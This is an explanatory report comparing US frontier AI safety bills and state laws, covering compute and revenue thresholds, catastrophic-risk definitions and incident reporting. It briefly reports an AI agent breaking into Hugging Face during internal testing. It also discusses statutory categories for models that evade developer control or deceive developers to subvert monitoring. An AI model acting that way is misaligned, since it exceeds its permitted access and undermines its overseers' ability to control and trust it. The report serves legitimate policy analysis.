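# Safety testing, red-teaming and whistleblower protection in frontier AI bills: what they require and where they overlap

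## What are frontier AI bills, and which of them are law?

Frontier AI bills are proposed laws for the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models. American legislators have written them since 2024, first in state legislatures and then in Congress. By December 2026, Congress had enacted none, but three state bills had become law: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315.

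In all three state laws, a frontier model is a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. Illinois defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fit this definition, but a program that only reads X-rays does not, however much computing went into it.

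Developers train a model by feeding it very large amounts of text, code and images and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the output improves. Deployment means making the model available to third parties, for example through an app. The developer's own staff and software may use the model to write code or run experiments before deployment, sometimes for months. The laws' term for this is internal use.

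The difference between deployment and internal use matters in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside an internal test and involved an unreleased model. Two days after the disclosure, two members of Congress introduced a bill on emergency shutdowns, but it covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing, so it might not cover the breach. The state laws, by contrast, require large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

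Catastrophic risk is the statutory term for a risk of mass casualties or about $1 billion in damage from one of a few causes, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Legislators single out a few developers because they expect such dangers to appear first in the most capable models, which only a few companies can afford to train. A narrow law also spares small firms. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defended a federal bill on that ground, saying that it let smaller innovators build technology instead of working through red tape (press release, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The weakness of using computing power to decide which models to cover is that it measures the size of a training run and gives little direct information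 about how dangerous the resulting model is. That objection figured heavily in the defeat of the first frontier bill.

Most of the bills draw on the same stock of provisions:

- Thresholds of computing and money decide which developers the law covers and which of them carry the heavier duties.
- Testing duties require a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and to summarise its assessments in a transparency report when it releases a model.
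- Outside checks range from disclosing whether independent evaluators took part to hiring an auditor every year.
- Incident reports tell a government agency about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone.
- Whistleblower provisions forbid a developer to punish certain employees who report a serious danger.
- Enforcement in the three state laws lies with the state attorney general, who can seek civil penalties.

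### From the California veto to three state laws

California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the first of these bills to reach a governor. It would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold a model back if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

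In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He argued that regulation should be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities develop.

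Newsom then asked a group of academics for proposals, and their June 2025 report emphasized transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, adopted much of this. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 still selects models by the computing used to train them, although most of the veto message objected to this. The obligations on developers changed far more. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and it requires reports of serious incidents. It does not require a shutdown capability or an audit, or ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk.

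New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after agreeing with lawmakers to rewrite it through a chapter amendment, a second bill that alters the one just signed. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, it passed the second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought New York's definitions, framework and transparency report close to California's. New York kept a much shorter deadline for incident reports and created an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Descriptions of the RAISE Act from 2025 usually cover the earlier text, not the amended version that developers will have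 to follow.

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act largely follows the California and New York laws, but it is the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor. Its effective date is also 1 January 2027, although according to Morrison Foerster the duties to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit begin only on 1 January 2028. From the start of 2027, a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois.

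Utah's HB 286 did not become law. The bill, by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required public safety plans and incident reports from large developers and given whistleblowers a right to sue. It passed a House committee without a dissenting vote, but on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

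### The bills in Congress

The Trump administration has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to draft a framework under which developers may give the government early access to their models, and it ruled out any compulsory licence or clearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In September the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the president on internal and external safety audits. The bills in Congress would make parts of these arrangements mandatory.

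Two of them date from 2025. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect workers who report dangers or violations at AI companies. Representative Jay Obernolte (Republican) leads it in the House and Senator Chuck Grassley (Republican) in the Senate. The House version went to the Education and Workforce Committee in May 2025. As of late November 2026, the committee had not held a markup, the session in which it would amend the bill and vote on it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced in September 2025, goes further on testing than any of the state laws. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they take part. Neither bill has become law.

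The most developed House proposal began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released for comment on 4 June 2026 without formally introducing it. The draft covered subjects from research funding and teacher training to safety rules for the largest models. For three years, it would also have displaced state laws on how developers build AI models. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a single bill might have had to pass through eight committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. The House Science Committee approved its share of the pieces in July, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor.

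The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July. (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the introduction to June, the month of the draft.) The bill would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about those models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

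On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would leave stricter state laws standing, whereas the July text would block new state obligations in the areas it covers. The revision would also add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. As of 26 November she had published no bill text for it. Obernolte, who wrote the July text with her, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and she may go ahead without him.

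Also on 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would include safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and it too would let states go further. The sponsors were still collecting comments before writing the text. Senator Mark Warner's framework of July 2026 uses the same short name for a different proposal, a testing process under the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

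Narrower bills each address a single power. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), the shutdown bill that followed the Hugging Face disclosure. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require developers to give covered models to the National Security Agency for review before release. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further. They want to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists.

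The Senate has held its own talks, led by Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In mid-September negotiators were considering a duty of care that would let the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any markup would have to wait until the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. By November he spoke of common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

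The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. Its sponsors can introduce the same text again, but it gets a new number and starts over in committee. This applies to the FRONTIER Act and the bills from 2025, but not to the SAFE AI Act, which is only an outline. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation, and no agreement on whether federal rules should displace state ones.

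Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most legislation needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. President Trump, who has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, can veto whatever passes, and an override takes two thirds of both chambers. A federal frontier law in 2027 is possible, but probably only with substantial Republican support or the president's consent. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will join the House.

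The table gives the position in early December 2026. None of the federal proposals has an effective date, because none has passed.

| Bill | Sponsor or governor | Status | Effective date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (California) | Sen. Scott Wiener | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | None |
| SB 53 (California) | Sen. Scott Wiener | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Assemblymember Alex Bores, Sen. Andrew Gounardes | Signed 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
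| SB 315 (Illinois) | Gov. J.B. Pritzker (signed) | Signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| HB 286 (Utah) | Rep. Doug Fiefia | Died in the state Senate, 2026 | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Rep. Jay Obernolte, Sen. Chuck Grassley | Introduced May 2025; no House markup | None |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sens. Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal | Introduced September 2025 | None |
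| Great American AI Act | Reps. Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan | Discussion draft, 4 June 2026; since split up | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Reps. Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan | Introduced 23 July 2026; Trahan is revising it | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Ted Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | Introduced 23 July 2026; in committee | None |
| American AI Security Act | Reps. Josh Gottheimer, Mike Lawler | Introduced 10 November 2026; in committee | None |
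| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer | Outline, 19 November 2026 | None |
| Senate negotiations | Sens. Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar | No agreed bill | None |

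## Which models and developers do the bills cover?

Most of the bills apply one test to the model and another to the company that trained it. A model is covered only if training it took a very large amount of computing, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The two earliest bills also set a minimum training cost. The company test determines which developers have the heavier duties.

| Bill | Test for the model | Test for the heavier duties |
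| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in computing | None |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | The same, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million spent in total on computing for frontier models |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
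| FRONTIER Act, highest tier | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |

### Training cost

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required developers to use average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training to calculate whether a model met the $100 million threshold. A company that owned its chips would have priced them as if it had rented them. Spending on salaries and data did not count toward the threshold.

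The bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on additional data. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have created a new covered model and become its developer. Several of the original developer's duties also extended to "derivatives", such as unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. As worded, the clause on lightly fine-tuned copies excluded any whose fine-tuning cost $10 million or less.

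The first version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used the same two figures to define a frontier model but counted only the final training run, which left out failed and exploratory runs. It also counted a model made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller model with similar capabilities.

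That rule was narrow because the bill's duties fell only on "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would have owned a frontier model without being a large developer. The rule mainly affected companies that had already paid for a full-scale model and then made a cheaper one from it.

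To see how computing turns into dollars, take a training run of exactly 10^26 FLOP on chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second. Chips never reach their full speed in training, partly because data has to move between them, so assume 40% utilisation. Each chip then does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, and the run needs

10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

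With 30,000 chips, that is a little over three months. At $2 per chip-hour it costs about $139 million. The result is sensitive to every assumption:

| Operations per second per chip | Utilisation | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^15 | 40% | $2.00 | 69 million | $139 million |
| 10^15 | 30% | $3.00 | 93 million | $278 million |
| 10^15 | 40% | $1.40 | 69 million | $97 million |
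| 10^15 | 60% | $2.00 | 46 million | $93 million |
| 2 × 10^15 | 40% | $2.00 | 35 million | $69 million |

The last row could describe a faster chip or the same chip using less precise arithmetic. The bills count operations regardless of precision, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can do roughly twice as many counted operations per hour for the same rent.

A model had to meet both thresholds to be covered, so the stricter one determined coverage. In the first row, $100 million buys only about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so the computing threshold is stricter. In the last row, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs less than $100 million, so a model needs about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to be covered. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed dollar figure exempts larger and larger models. SB 1047 would have made this permanent. Inside Global Tech pointed out that the responsible state agency could have changed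 the computing threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million figure, which would have risen with inflation.

At the prices in the first row, the $5 million distillation test corresponds to about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is roughly 1/28 of the main threshold and the lowest compute level of any test in these bills.

New York dropped both cost tests and the distillation rule when it amended the RAISE Act as part of a political compromise. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text, then negotiated the compromise with the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. The resulting $500 million revenue test is identical to California's, which may make it easier for large developers to comply in both states, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends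 the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

There is also a practical case for the change, because a company's accounts show its revenue, whereas developers estimated the cost of a training run themselves, and reasonable assumptions could put the same run above or below $100 million. Some summaries still mix the two versions. One in the National Law Review combines the $500 million revenue test with the old cost and distillation tests, but the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the article containing the old tests.

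### Computing power

All three state laws now identify a frontier model solely by the amount of computation used to train it. Their threshold of 10^26 FLOP predates the laws. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that it matches the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. A training run of that size costs about $14 million at the prices in the first row above.

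The state laws add up all the training that goes into a model. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that adjusts the model based on scores for its attempts at tasks) and other material modifications. A model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train is not a frontier model, but it becomes one if its developer adds 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. A developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

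SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act cover anyone who has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 FLOP, even if training is not finished. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

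It is less clear whether the bills cover a company that downloads another developer's model and trains it further. The modified version may well be a frontier model, because its total computing includes the original training run. But the California and New York definitions of a frontier developer refer to the computing that the person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that the company's own share must exceed 10^26 FLOP. Otherwise the bills would cover small firms that make modest changes to very large open models, which legislators seem unlikely to have wanted.

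The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has nearly the same definition, but a typographical error puts the threshold at "10✖26", literally 260 operations. The sponsors evidently meant 10^26.

### Company size

Under the state laws, developers that meet only the computing threshold have the lighter duties, mainly a basic transparency report and incident reports. The heavier duties, including the frontier AI framework, apply only to large frontier developers, whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Revenue from any line of business counts, as does the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. A small AI laboratory inside a large corporation is therefore a large frontier developer once it trains a frontier model. Money raised from investors is not revenue, so an independent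 laboratory that sells almost nothing is exempt from the heavier duties even if it has raised billions.

The FRONTIER Act measures AI activity more directly. To qualify as a large frontier developer under its July text, a company must have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months, again counting its affiliates. The spending includes training, modification, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it. These thresholds average about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending a year.

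The state and federal size tests can give opposite results. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue over three years and $2 billion in AI spending would be large under the federal bill but not under the state laws. A software company with $600 million in annual revenue and $200 million in annual AI spending would be large under the state laws but not under the federal bill. A laboratory with no revenue would not be large under either test.

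The bill's highest tier, "very large frontier developer", covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same 36 months. These developers would also undergo an adequacy assessment by a licensed outside organisation.

Few companies were known to meet even the computing test when SB 53 took effect. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, and OpenAI as the only large one. The second claim is doubtful because xAI had merged with the social network X in March 2025, and X's revenue, which the affiliate rule would add to xAI's, was well above $500 million.

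The list of two was also a minimum, because Google and Anthropic do not publish how much computation they used to train their leading models. SB 53 does not require them to. Its transparency reports must state a model's languages and intended uses, but not its training computation, so outsiders usually have to estimate whether a model is above the threshold.

New York will probably publish the first official list of covered developers. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the office must publish the names of those that have filed. The list will omit frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue, because they don't have to file. The number of these smaller developers will probably grow fastest, since the computing threshold is fixed while the price of reaching it is falling.

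### Do the thresholds pick out dangerous models?

Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a smaller model might be as dangerous as a large one, applies to every law in the table. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with less computing. If a model needs 10^26 FLOP today to give useful help with a biological weapon, a later one may need a tenth of that and fall below the threshold. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

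Legislators expect new dangers to appear first at the frontier. If they do, the largest developers will test for a dangerous capability and report on it before cheaper models acquire it, which gives the government some time to respond. How much time depends on how quickly other developers catch up. For that later stage, SB 53 provides only the possibility of another law.

Through distillation, a developer can use a frontier model's output to train a much smaller model with similar abilities, at far below 10^26 FLOP. New York has dropped its rule on distillation, so none of the three state definitions now mentions the technique. This gap is less serious when a large developer distils its own model, because it must already have assessed the original for catastrophic risk. Another company that distils the model may have no duties at all and may leave out the original's safeguards. New York's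 old rule would also have missed many such companies because of its $100 million test for developers.

The opposite complaint is that the laws burden rich companies whose models are harmless, since revenue doesn't measure a model's danger. A company could earn all of its $500 million from selling furniture, for example, but the laws would cover it only if it also trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. At that scale, it is reasonable to ask whether the model is dangerous. The burden is also limited. A California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 observed that the bill set no specific standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer with a harmless model can report that it tested the model and found no such risks.

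Small companies with dangerous models are the more serious problem. A firm might train a specialised model for designing proteins or viruses. Such a model can be hazardous with far less than 10^26 FLOP, and it may not be a foundation model, because it is not designed for general output. The frontier laws do not regulate it at any threshold. A well-funded laboratory might instead train a true frontier model before it has much revenue. It must then publish the basic report and notify the state of critical safety incidents, but it does not need a framework or a summary of its risk assessments. In California and New York, the civil penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large frontier developers, so the laboratory would not face them if it neglected these duties.

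The revenue test is hard to defend in that second case, because a company that can spend more than $100 million on a single training run can also afford to write a safety framework. Spending is a better guide than revenue to a developer's resources and the scale of its work, so the FRONTIER Act's test is the better designed of the two. However, even its low revenue requirement leaves out a laboratory that sells nothing.

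The case for using computing power as the threshold is stronger, mostly because the alternatives are difficult to apply. A law could regulate models by what they can do, but a developer learns that only by testing the finished model, and the threshold is meant to decide who has to test. Developers know roughly how much computing power they will use in advance, and a cloud provider's records can confirm it. SB 53 lists similar criteria for any future definition: whether a developer can tell beforehand that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Computing power works reasonably well for choosing which models need scrutiny, but it is a poor basis for concluding that a model below the threshold is safe.

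### How the thresholds change

Training methods and prices change quickly, so it matters who can revise the thresholds. Of the bills, SB 1047 would have given an agency the most power to do so. California's Government Operations Agency would have had to reset the computing thresholds every year from 2027, up or down, with the approval of a new nine-member board. It would have had to consider how much computing had gone into models that were reasonably likely to cause critical harm.

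Under SB 53, the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer can change only if the legislature passes another bill. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. It must follow a federal definition where that is consistent with the purposes of the act.

New York's office can add reporting requirements and write rules to implement the RAISE Act. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, contrasts this authority with California's reliance on recommendations. The difference may be smaller for the thresholds, since the rulemaking section does not mention the definitions and a rule that replaced a number in the statute would invite a legal challenge. The office must also recommend updates to the law in its annual reports, which begin in 2028.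 Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* calls for similar recommendations from 2029.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary of commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. The official would have to aim for thresholds that include the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. These instructions conflict if better training methods reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model, because the threshold should then fall but the official could not lower it.

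Raising the thresholds sometimes makes sense. Once dozens of companies can afford 10^26 FLOP, a fixed number would cover developers well behind the frontier, and inflation lowers any dollar threshold in real terms. The power to raise them solves that problem and protects companies from sudden new duties. But it can't extend the act to small, efficient models that are dangerous, so Congress would have to amend the act to cover them.

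### Universities and territorial reach

The first RAISE Act excluded accredited colleges and universities from the definition of a large developer to the extent that they were doing academic research. The amended version keeps an exemption for academic research but limits it to institutions "in New York state", and adds one for Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state. On that wording, a university in Massachusetts whose frontier model runs in New York would not be exempt. SB 53 has no academic exemption. This matters little at present, because few universities could spend $139 million on one training run. One that did might well count as a large frontier developer in California, since a big university's revenue can exceed $500 million.

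New York's law covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Illinois limits its filing requirement in nearly the same words. California's SB 53 has no such limit, so Morrison Foerster concludes that it may reach developers outside the state. None of the three definitions of a frontier developer requires the developer to be American. A foreign company that offers a frontier model to New Yorkers therefore falls within the text of New York's law, though the state may have trouble collecting a penalty. The FRONTIER Act would apply to models available or in use in interstate or foreign commerce.

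In practice, the state limits exclude few commercial models. A developer that offers a chatbot nationwide deploys it in California, New York and Illinois, and is unlikely to block customers there to avoid publishing a framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as a de facto national standard. The limits could matter more for a model that a company keeps for internal use. If the company has no staff or data centres in New York, it may have no obligations under that state's law until it releases the model there.

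## What counts as an extreme harm, and when must an incident be reported?

A developer that meets the thresholds does not have to plan for every harm its models might do. The framework, the risk assessments and the reports on internal use concern only catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

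- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois define extreme harm in almost the same words. A risk has to meet every part of the definition, so each part excludes some dangers.

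### The parts of the definition

SB 53 does not define "foreseeable" or "material" or attach a probability to either. In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could anticipate it, and material if it is large enough to affect a decision. A 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model helps to start a deadly epidemic would presumably be material, and a 1 in 10 billion chance would not. Between those figures, the developer first judges whether a risk is material, and a court might later disagree.

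A model can "materially contribute" to a harm without causing it. Helping a terrorist grow a pathogen can count, even though the terrorist is the one who releases it. The contribution can come from developing, storing, using or deploying the model, so a catastrophic risk can exist long before the model is released, for example if the developer keeps the weights on a poorly protected server.

Either measure of harm is enough on its own, but the two cannot be combined. An attack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither threshold. Property can be intangible, such as data, but a fall in a company's share price does not count. It is less clear whether lost income counts. If a cyberattack closes several ports for a week and costs businesses $3 billion in sales without damaging anything, a court would have to decide whether they had lost property. The New York State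 Senate's text of the original RAISE Act counted damage to "rights in money or property", which might have covered the lost sales more easily.

The words "single incident" exclude harms that are large only in total. If a chatbot encourages 60 users to seriously injure themselves, in 60 unrelated conversations over a year, more than 50 people are hurt, but no single incident comes near the threshold. The same is true if fraudsters use a model to take $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, for a total of $2 billion. One program that attacks 500 hospitals in a night is probably a single incident. A campaign against the same hospitals over six months is harder to classify. SB 1047, by contrast, expressly covered a series of cyberattacks.

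The list of model behaviours largely omits cyberattacks that people direct. Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to write software for disabling a regional power grid, approves each step, and does $3 billion in damage. The weapons clause does not mention cyber weapons, and the cyberattack clause covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. The model also did not evade anyone's control, because it did what its user wanted. The state laws would therefore not count this as a catastrophic risk, although they would if the model had attacked the grid on its own.

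The definition also leaves out accidents, even ones that many people would call catastrophic. If a chemical company lets a model operate its valves and the model makes a mistake that kills 60 workers, the model has not built a weapon, attacked a computer system or escaped control. A human who made the same mistake might be guilty of negligence, but probably not of murder or assault. Workplace and chemical safety laws may still apply to the company that installed the model.

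SB 53 also lists three exclusions:

- **Public information.** A risk does not count if it comes from information that is available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A model that repeats a recipe from a textbook is within the exclusion. One that works out why a particular experiment failed probably is not, even if every fact it used is in some published paper. A developer cannot rely on the exclusion merely because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.
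- **Lawful federal activity.** If the armed forces use a model to plan a lawful strike, the deaths do not count.
- **Other software.** Harm from a model combined with other software does not count if the model did not materially contribute. Suppose that a railway uses a model to write passenger announcements and a fault in its separate signalling program causes a crash. The model added nothing to the danger. If the model had written the faulty signalling code, the exclusion would probably not apply. The main definition already requires a material contribution, so this exclusion changes little.

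### Critical harm and the federal definition

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act used the term "critical harm" instead of "catastrophic risk". A critical harm is an outcome, while a catastrophic risk is the chance of one, so the older bills had to combine the term with a standard of conduct, such as a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

| Bill | People | Money | What the model does |
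| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | "Mass casualties", without a number | At least $500 million | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, crimes with limited human oversight, comparable threats |
| Original RAISE Act | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, autonomous criminal conduct |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and four crimes, evasion of control |
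| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | The same, plus help with cyber weapons |

SB 1047 had the widest definition. The law firm Pillsbury lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as a separate category, so the power grid case would have counted. An earlier version of the bill also had a residual category for "other comparably severe threats to public safety and security", according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. The chemical plant accident might have fallen under it. But with such a category, a developer can't know in advance everything it has to test for.

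New York's amendment lowered the victim threshold from 100 to 51 but narrowed other parts of the definition. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that the new wording specifies harm from a single incident. The amendment also replaced a general reference to autonomous crime with California's short list of crimes. The old text would have covered arson by an autonomous model more clearly, unless prosecutors could also describe the fire as murder or assault.

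The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act follows California except in the weapons clause. It adds cyber weapons, a term the bill does not define but which would probably cover the gang's attack on the power grid. It also replaces "expert-level" help with help that "is not publicly available". A model that guides a beginner through a simple but unpublished step in making a weapon might therefore meet the federal wording but not California's.

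### Critical safety incidents

Incident reports depend on a second definition, which is the same in all three state laws. A critical safety incident is any of these events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out of the developer's systems, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
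4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Weight theft or loss of control counts if even one person is injured, but not if the only harm is property damage. Summaries sometimes leave out the injury requirement. The National Law Review (2026), for example, describes the Illinois category only as "certain unauthorized access to frontier-model weights". The FRONTIER Act removes the requirement, so unauthorised access to the weights or loss of control of the model is reportable by itself.

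| Event | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A spy copies a model's weights; no one is hurt | Not reportable | Reportable |
| The spy later uses the copy in an attack that injures one person | Reportable | Already reportable when the theft occurred |
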